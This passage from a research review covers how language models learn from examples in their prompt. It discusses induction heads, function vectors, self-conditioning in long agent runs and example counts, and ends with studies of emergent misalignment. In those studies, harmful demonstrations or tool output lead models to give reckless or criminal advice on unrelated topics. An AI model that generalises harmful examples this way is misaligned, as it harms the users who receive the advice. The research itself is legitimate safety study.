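- **Ablation.** Switch off a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output, and see whether the label changes.
- **Activation patching.** Run the model on two prompts, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and see whether the label changes.

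Only ablation and patching support a causal claim, because they change something inside the model and measure the result. A probe that detects topic shows only that the hidden states contain information about topic. The probe would probably also detect topic in a model that classified purely by sentiment, since that model's states would still encode that the review is about noodles. The grouping that Mondorf and colleagues found in puzzle representations has the same limitation.

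Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, add that a probe can often reach high accuracy easily, especially when the property is simple and each state is a long list of numbers. They also point out that ablating a head by setting its output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, so accuracy may fall simply because of the disruption. Using the head's average output instead reduces this problem.

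### Induction heads

The *induction head* in Gibson and colleagues' small transformer looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and those in language models do the same with tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which such a head continues with "sat". It does this together with a head in an earlier layer:

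1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the state for "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. The model reaches the second "cat" and has to predict the next token.
3. The induction head gives most of its attention to the token whose state records a preceding "cat", which is "sat".
4. It raises the probability of "sat".

The procedure works for any pair of tokens. To find induction heads, the researchers repeat a random sequence that the model can't have memorised and look for heads that attend to the right place and promote the token there.

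In a prompt of labelled reviews, an attention head that matched only the word "Label:" would make the model more likely to output whatever had followed that word earlier. This would help the model answer with 0 or 1 instead of writing another review, but the choice between 0 and 1 would not depend on the new review.

Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues tested one on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions and often passed over lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. In the review prompt, a head that matched reviews by tone would promote the sentiment label, and one that matched them by subject would promote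 the topic label. The test doesn't show which similarity would have the stronger effect, because its labels depended on both words.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In small models made only of attention layers, switching these heads off removed almost all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, where their main evidence was that induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. They also warned that switching off one head can understate its importance if another head does a similar job.

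### What repetition does to an answer

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured how strongly models continue a repeated pattern. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", LLaMA-7B's probability of writing "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions had a large effect on every OPT and LLaMA model they tested, even when the repeated text was a string of random words.

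Yan and colleagues kept a pair of tokens fixed and replaced everything around it with random tokens at each repetition. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 after several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, almost regardless of the distance. The effect was stronger in larger models. They attribute it to training text, because in Wikipedia a word becomes more likely to recur the more often it has already appeared in a passage.

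This tendency helps a model learn the form of an answer. When the researchers replaced the questions and the text of the options in multiple-choice demonstrations with random tokens, LLaMA-65B was still just as likely to answer with one of the letters A to D. It became much less likely to do so when they changed the option letters and the word "Answer:" in the demonstrations.

To test for harm, they rearranged the options so that D was the correct answer to every demonstration. The table shows accuracy on 1,140 exam questions, with equal numbers for each letter. The last column is calculated from the other two.

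| Demonstrations | Correct answer A, B or C | Correct answer D | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Five, with the usual mix of answers | 64.4% | 59.5% | 63.2% |
| Five, all with the answer D | 58.1% | 77.2% | 62.8% |

The pattern pushed the model strongly towards D, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so a tester would have to break down the results by correct answer to notice the shortcut.

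A planted phrase had less effect. Yan and colleagues added a sentence such as "Looking forward to your choice." to demonstrations with the answer D and to every test question. They report that one such demonstration raised accuracy on D questions by 14 percentage points, but the phrase had lowered the starting score. Accuracy was 4 points higher than with one ordinary demonstration, and with five demonstrations the difference was 2 points.

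All these measurements are of a model's output. They fit what induction heads would produce, but Yan and colleagues did not switch off any heads to check whether induction heads were the cause.

### False labels and late layers

Halawi and colleagues looked inside the model. They gave models up to 40 demonstrations with systematically wrong labels, for example calling every sports story "Business" and every business story "Science". With 40 of these, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correctly labelled ones, averaged over 14 datasets.

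They then read the model's prediction at each layer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. Because this method needs no trained classifier, a correct reading shows that the answer is already in a form the output step can use, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe.

Correct and false demonstrations gave similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. The researchers call this decline *overthinking*, because further processing makes the answer worse, and observed it in all 11 models they tested.

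The table shows accuracy with false demonstrations when they switched off parts of the late layers.

| Model | Full model | Late attention heads off | Late token-by-token blocks off | Late layers off entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

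For GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads recovered as much accuracy as removing the late layers. With correct demonstrations, switching off these heads lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. The differences for GPT-NeoX are within the margin of error, so the clearest result comes from one model. The choice of layer also matters, since stopping GPT-NeoX at layer 27 instead of 32 did better than the full model on 14 of 16 datasets.

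Halawi and colleagues next looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They chose the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, using a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. These heads also promoted the false labels they attended to. Setting their output to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads did little. The gap narrowed by about 31% when the demonstrations had random labels and by 15% when half the labels were correct.

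This is causal evidence that the five heads help the model copy false labels. Most of the gap remained, so other components must also contribute, unless the disruption from zeroing the heads hid part of their effect.

The attention heads that Halawi and colleagues call *false induction heads* copy the labels of similar examples in the prompt. A model could use the same copying to learn an unfamiliar labelling that the user intended. The false labels were consistent, so a model that repeated them was following its demonstrations, just as in the reversed-label experiments. Removing the heads did little harm when the labels were correct, probably because the models had already learned these tasks in training. Removing them permanently could do more harm on a task that the model has to learn from its prompt.

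In a further test, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with A and B and again assigned them the wrong way round. Accuracy at the early layers was no longer better than chance, which suggests that the correct readings from those layers depend on the usual meanings of the label words. The effect also depended on the prompt's format. With ten of the 15 layouts tested for a film-review prompt, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers. Four layouts did not show this pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels.

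### Heads that carry a task

Copying can't explain every case of in-context learning. If a prompt pairs some countries with their capitals and then asks about another country, the right answer usually isn't in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task itself. They located it by patching:

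1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output in the second run with its average from the first, and calculate

effect = *P*(right answer, with the copied output) − *P*(right answer, without it).

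For example, if copying one head's output raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 25%, that head's effect is 15 percentage points. The researchers took the heads with the largest average effects across tasks (ten in GPT-J) and summed those heads' average outputs for one task to get that task's *function vector*. They then added this vector to the model's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six simple tasks.

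| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got right with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector can even override the wording of a prompt. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with various words in place of x, and added the vector for opposites. The model then produced the word's opposite 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the vector.

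*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score well above average on the other, so removing induction heads could remove some of the function-vector mechanism too.

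To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads but left the strongest function-vector heads on. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations no more than switching off random heads did. Switching off function-vector heads while leaving the strongest induction heads on lowered accuracy considerably. They switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages, and the main result also held when they used zeros.

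The conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises mostly because the studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which reflects every way that earlier text can help. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads were also essential in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), where models had to predict artificial sequences of tokens. Switching off these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

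Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps a model develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

Their results don't rule out label copying as a source of error. In classification, unlike in the capitals task, the answer is one of a few words that have probably already appeared in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues also chose heads that match inputs of the same class, whereas Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their response to repeated random tokens. The heads that Todd and colleagues found also attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, so some heads may both copy labels and carry information about the task. Todd's and Halawi's teams both studied GPT-J, so comparing their lists of heads could test this directly.

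### Format mixed with the task

A function vector may encode more than the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, including opposites and plurals, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

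The researchers also searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In all four models, none of the five highest-ranked heads of this kind was among the five that most affected the answer.

They then tested both vectors on prompts with three examples of opposites followed by two of translation into French. Given "salty" as the next word, Llama 3.1 70B gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers added vectors for opposites taken from prompts in each format. The table shows which token's probability increased most, and by how many percentage points.

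| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin its answer like a multiple-choice option. This suggests one way a prompt's form could affect an answer, since the heads with the most influence carry information about the format as well as the task. Opiełka and colleagues did not test whether this causes the accuracy differences found in studies of prompt sensitivity. Smaller changes of layout may matter less. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, written in 20 other templates, GPT-J's accuracy still rose from 32.3% to 76.2%.

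The concept vectors show that a model can contain information without using it much. The model has a representation of "opposite" that is fairly independent of format, and researchers can change its answer by adding that representation to the hidden state. But in the patching tests, the heads that carry it had little influence on the model's ordinary answers. Adding concept vectors also generally had a smaller effect than adding function vectors from the matching format, and very little effect when the prompt had no demonstrations.

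### What the experiments leave untested

These methods require access to a model's internal states, so the researchers used models with public weights, most of them far smaller and older than the leading commercial systems. The tasks are also simple, often with a one-word answer. Lampinen and colleagues observe that most research on the mechanisms of in-context learning covers only input-output pairs, although models also adapt to instructions, explanations and roles. The mechanisms for these may interact or interfere with one another.

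None of the experiments traced a choice between an intended rule and a spurious feature that fit the same demonstrations. False labels contradict the usual rule, and in Opiełka and colleagues' mixed prompts each example illustrates only one of the two tasks. A researcher could study this choice by writing two clearer versions of the film and restaurant prompt, with extra examples that support sentiment in one and topic in the other. If the model labelled the noodle review 1 after the sentiment version and 0 after the topic version, the researcher could copy each head's output from the topic run into the sentiment run. Any head that changed the answer from 1 to 0 would be a candidate for carrying the choice of rule, and ablating it on the original prompt would show whether it affects the answer there too.

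## Evidence from long tasks and applied work

The experiments on models' internals mostly used short prompts with demonstrations written by researchers. In a long conversation or an agent's run, much of the prompt is text the model wrote earlier, and the model can imitate that text too. People who write prompts for applied work face the related question of how many examples to supply.

### How earlier answers become demonstrations

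A chat program normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. By the tenth turn, the prompt contains nine requests, each followed by the model's reply, in the same layout as a prompt with nine demonstrations. The layout doesn't show whether the replies were right, and someone can also insert invented replies, including harmful ones.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents mimic their own previous responses as if these were examples to follow, which makes them explore less. The imitation was stronger when an agent reached the same state after a longer history.

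Models also appear to imitate their earlier responses regardless of quality. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o rated how closely a model's final answer in a conversation followed its preceding response. Most answers followed it closely, and the ratings were statistically indistinguishable whether the preceding response was good or bad.

### A task that is easy at every step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own errors cause further errors. The prompt gives the model a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their values and adds them to a running total. The table shows two turns with two words each.

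| Words given | Values | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| alarm, coach | 88, −31 | 57 |
| doubt, cable | −64, −32 | −39 |

The task requires no outside knowledge or planning from the model. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B did best in this experiment, which gave one word per turn and allowed no reasoning. It was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, and its chance of a faultless run fell below one half within 15 turns.

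A longer prompt might be harder to process whatever it contains, or the model might be responding to its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format:

1. They made every earlier answer correct. A decline between turn 1 and turn 100 then can't come from errors in the history, so they attributed it to length.
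2. They stayed at turn 100 and raised the share of wrong answers in the history. The length hardly changes, so any further decline comes from the errors.

Accuracy declined in both tests. The decline in the second test reflects *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. Larger models stayed more accurate as the history grew longer. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but all three became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in it rose.

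*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) similarly reports that, in long written answers, accuracy fell with length even when the share of correct earlier answers stayed the same. Whether the earlier answers were correct also strongly affected later ones.

### Carrying an old error forward

A wrong total can affect later answers without making the model any worse at adding. Suppose the true total is 50, the history records 60, and the next value is 5. A model that continues from the history answers 65, while one that re-adds all the values answers 55. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as accurate if the model correctly updated its previous total, so 65 would count as right and 55 as wrong.

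This definition is hard to reconcile with their results for reasoning models, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers, which suggests that these models would have answered 55. If the researchers instead scored answers against the true total, they would have marked 65 wrong, and part of the measured effect would be old errors carried forward rather than new mistakes.

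*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolated this carry-over with a simpler task. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B processed up to 400 records, one per message. For each record it had to write a counter, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in its conversation history.

In 20 runs, Serval raised one counter in the history to 10 above its true value, and the model continued from the wrong number every time. Because the model still added 1 correctly, every later line would have passed a test of the update but failed a comparison with the true count. When each later message began with the last correct value, the model returned to the true count within two steps in every run.

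### Irrelevant text and a lost count

Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without added text. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, counting failed in all 20 runs. Any effect on copying codes and adding numbers was much smaller, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

Relevant text also caused counting errors. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in spotting duplicates, but the counter again failed in all 20 runs. When the task's rules were repeated before each record, the model miscounted in six of eight runs and made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight.

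A further experiment kept the irrelevant block and tested possible repairs over 200 steps. The reminder stated the last correct counter value.

| Added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Reminder before every record | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| One reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

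The repeated reminder worked and neutral text of the same length did not, so the extra length did not cause the recovery. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, and four recovered but later went wrong again.

The reminder came from a program that already had the correct count. This is practical for a number that ordinary software can track, but not for a judgement that only the model can make. The experiment also used one small model and a counter that only goes up by 1.

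### Attempts to stop self-conditioning

Reasoning before each answer gave the best result in Sinha and colleagues' tests. At turn 100, the Qwen3 reasoning models were about equally accurate whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. The researchers also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making each new attempt more independent.

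Ordinary chain of thought did not have the same effect. If the history showed only their answers, Gemma 3 models stopped writing their reasoning after a few turns, following the form of their own earlier output over the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore left the reasoning in the history. When they inserted histories with faulty reasoning, accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

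They also told models to check the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma models at first, but checking made them reach their input limit sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the prompt, considerably improved the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B. Smaller windows worked better. A window also shortens the prompt, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors. The method suits a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. It would fail on a task that depends on something from 50 turns earlier, and it keeps the latest total even if that total is wrong.

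Wan and colleagues tried to reduce imitation through training. They generated responses to the same state with long and short histories, then trained the model to prefer the kind that imitated less. The method doesn't require scoring whether an action succeeded. They report less imitation and better performance across eight agent environments and a research task.

The finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning may not extend to harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts contained errors structured like the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking fully removed the effect. The results may differ partly because a failed attempt contains a whole line of reasoning that the model can copy, while the history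 in the adding task contained only totals.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests newer commercial models by comparing how often a model solves each problem with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the paper concludes that earlier errors can mislead even a model that was initially confident. But a correlation doesn't show how much accuracy fell, since it would be perfect even if the errors halved a model's success rate on every problem.

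An agent's mistakes can also persist outside its prompt. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments inserted histories without an environment. In the adding task, correcting the history removes the mistake completely. But if an agent has moved a file to the wrong folder, deleting that step from its log leaves the file there and removes the information the agent needs to find it.

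### How many examples to supply

In applied work, people choose examples to improve accuracy, and they often assume that more examples are better. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, using two existing datasets of software requirements. Seven models had to separate functional requirements, which describe what a program must do, from non-functional ones, such as speed and security. The researchers gave the models up to 160 examples, mostly choosing those that shared the most distinctive words with the requirement to be classified.

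On the larger of their two datasets, most models did best with about 5 to 20 examples:

| Model | As the number of examples grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Rose to a peak, then gradually declined |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rose, then levelled off |
| Mistral-7B | Kept improving |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Declined from the start |

The researchers call the decline *over-prompting*. The design doesn't show what caused it. Because they picked the most similar examples first, a larger set was both longer and less relevant on average, and either change could lower accuracy. On a harder version of the task with 12 categories, the two GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

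The best number of examples also seems to depend on how well the labels match the model's training. The 12-category data followed an old version of an international standard. After the researchers relabelled it to fit the current version, every model performed best with fewer examples than before. They suggest that the new labels matched the models' training better. However, they also reduced the number of categories from 12 to nine, which may have made the task easier.

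Over-prompting may occur because a model loses track of a long prompt rather than because it generalises spuriously. With more than 20 examples, Llama-3.2-3B sometimes labelled every requirement as functional and sometimes appeared to guess. Both behaviours can occur without a misleading pattern in the examples, and the study included no disambiguating test that could reveal one.

### Examples for reasoning models

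Reasoning models raise a further problem, because an example in the prompt shows them how to reason as well as what to answer. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, rewriting its multiple-choice science questions as open ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became less accurate with each added example. Its developers had *distilled* it from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had trained it on the larger model's output.

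Three other models also did worse with examples, whether the example solutions were short and written by people or long and written by a reasoning model.

| Model | No examples | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 44.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 51.8% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.2% | 53.7% | 50.1% |

Xiong and colleagues had another language model divide each chain of thought into steps and mark which steps supported or contradicted others. The share of Qwen3-32B's steps that connected to more than one later step fell from 84% without examples to 28% with long solutions in the prompt, while the average number of steps hardly changed, from 19 to 18. The model seems to have copied the linear structure of the examples and explored fewer alternatives. Branching correlated with accuracy, but that doesn't prove that the loss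 of branching caused the errors.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for mathematics. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Examples | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
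| 2 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 43.3% |

Every model scored best with one example, though the 7B model did equally well with four. The advantage of one example over five is less certain than the advantage of one over none. For the largest model, the difference between one and five examples was four problems out of 30.

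Both studies tested the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Examples hurt its performance in one study and helped in the other, so the model can't fully explain the conflict. Token selection doesn't explain it by itself either, because both teams always took the most probable token.

The most likely explanation is that Ge and colleagues' models were working badly without examples. The prompt without examples contained only the word "Question:", the problem and the word "Answer:". The 32-billion-parameter model interrupted itself with phrases such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per competition problem with this prompt, and fewer than three times with five examples. The examples may have helped mainly by stopping this repetition.

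Two other results support this explanation. On a broader set of mathematics problems, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, with no examples, raised the 32B model's accuracy from 42.3% to 75.6%. Five examples raised it to 79.0%, so most of the gain did not require examples. (On the competition problems, the phrase alone raised accuracy only to 13.3%.)

Without examples, the distilled Llama model, whose prompt was worded slightly differently, interrupted itself only about 60 times per competition problem and solved 36.7% of these problems, far more than any of the Qwen models. Five examples lowered its score to 23.3% and reduced its accuracy on four of the six datasets overall. Xiong and colleagues also found that examples hurt this model.

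Examples may therefore help a reasoning model when the prompt is poor but restrict it when it is already reasoning well. The difference in subject matter could also contribute. Testing the same models on both sets of questions, with both a bare prompt and a fuller one, would help separate these explanations.

### Developers' warnings and agents' logs

Ge and colleagues began their study because DeepSeek researchers had warned that worked examples might impair reasoning models. They found that most of DeepSeek's own distilled models did better with examples. Developers' advice is a sensible starting point, because they know what format they used in training and can compare versions of a model that outsiders never see. But a general warning doesn't establish how large the effect is or which tasks it applies to.

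Records of agents at work show particular failures on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one WebShop run, an agent looking for a product kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

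These percentages come from failed runs only, so they don't measure how often agents imitate their own mistakes overall. A log also can't show why an agent repeated itself. The shopping agent may have been copying its previous searches, or it may have failed to generate a better one. A developer could test this by restarting the agent from the same page several times, with and without the failed searches in its history, and comparing what it does next.

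## Harmful examples and answers to unrelated questions

Demonstrations can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. If a prompt contains examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice, followed by a question about loneliness, some models give reckless advice about loneliness too.

When harmful examples lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. Misaligned answers are harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to human values. The idea comes from research on fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In an example from OpenAI, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested serious crimes to someone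 who wanted money quickly.

### Why the rule is too broad

Eight examples of reckless financial advice fit both the rule "give reckless advice about money" and the wider rule "give reckless advice about anything". A question about loneliness tests which rule the model follows.

As in the film and restaurant prompt, neither rule is a logical mistake. The wider one is too broad because examples about money are weak evidence that a model should change its usual behaviour on every other subject.

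Dubiński and colleagues tried to exclude the wider rule in fine-tuning with harmless examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. The poisoned recipes were always for fish dishes, and the other recipes were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 1.4 to 8.7% of the time on three questions reworded to mention fishing, seafood or the sea. The harmless recipes had narrowed the rule, but not to fish recipes alone. The same test would work in a prompt, by adding sensible answers on other subjects to the reckless ones about money.

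### The same answers as examples and as documents

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt can also produce the effect. They attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that earlier prompts of this kind did two things at once. They set out the harmful answers in repeated blocks headed "Prompt" and "Response", then ended with an empty response for the model to fill. The model therefore read harmful text and also received an apparent invitation to write more of it. To separate the two, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed how they presented them:

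1. They took eight harmful answers from a dataset of risky financial advice or of dangerous advice about extreme sports.
2. In one version of the prompt, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, as a demonstration, and the prompt ended with an open response.
3. In the other version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult, without the original questions.
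4. They asked 64 test questions with each version. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Harmful answers about | Test questions | As demonstrations | As documents |
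|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4 | 1.4 |

The difference on all 64 questions was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, each with a margin of error of about ±10 points. Some of those questions touched on money, health or physical danger, so the rows for 35 questions are better evidence of a broad effect. In one case, someone felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off friends and family at home when given the demonstrations, while with the documents it suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people.

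The result doesn't depend on the automatic judge. People who didn't know which prompt had produced each response labelled 320 responses. They found misalignment in 31.3% (finance) and 26.3% (sports) of the responses that followed demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% of those that followed documents. The difference also appeared with 35 new questions and four different layouts. It was larger in that test, at 51 to 68 percentage points, but the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits.

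### What turns the effect on

The version of the prompt with documents lacks the other version's questions, alternating layout and open response, so Liu and colleagues tested intermediate versions on Gemini. They used one set of financial answers and 128 responses for each version.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
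| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

Keeping the questions and answers but labelling them as bad examples removed the effect completely, so the layout alone can't cause it. The instruction to continue isn't enough either, because it produced no misaligned responses when paired with sensible answers of matching length. With harmful answers, 54.3% of responses were misaligned for both finance and sports.

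The last two rows are weak evidence of spurious generalisation, however, because those prompts included an instruction to keep the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers. A model that then gives reckless advice about loneliness is roughly following that instruction. The 37.5% for plain demonstrations is stronger evidence, because that prompt included no instruction to imitate the earlier answers.

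### Chat histories and tool output

Harmful text can also reach a model through its conversation history or through a tool, an outside program whose output enters the prompt. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into genuine earlier turns of a conversation, either as the assistant's replies or as tool output. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses to the 35 new questions, first without and then with an instruction to continue the pattern.

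| Model and subject | Assistant's replies | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 → 52.4 | 0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 → 45.7 | 1.0 → 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0 → 35.2 | 0 → 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0 → 19.0 | 0 → 1.9 |

Gemini followed the instruction whichever source the answers came from. Grok, a model from xAI, followed it when the answers came from the assistant's replies but hardly ever when they came from tool output. This difference is large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the questions fell into only seven groups. Some of the Gemini figures may be too low, because in a small check a human rater judged all 11 sampled Gemini responses with the instruction to be misaligned, while the automatic judge had flagged two.

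Without the instruction, a history full of the assistant's own harmful replies had almost no effect. On the same 35 questions, financial demonstrations written out inside a single message produced 53 to 58% misaligned responses from Gemini, compared with 4.8% for real earlier turns. The gap is surprising because both prompts contain harmful answers to a series of questions. It may arise because an unfinished list of examples looks like a request to complete the list, while a new message in a conversation looks like a new question.

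### Models that resist it

Most of the other models showed little or no effect. Grok gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after demonstrations of harmful financial advice and 12.5% after demonstrations of false beliefs, but never after documents. Kimi K2.5 gave misaligned responses 6.2% of the time with false beliefs and 1.6% with financial advice.

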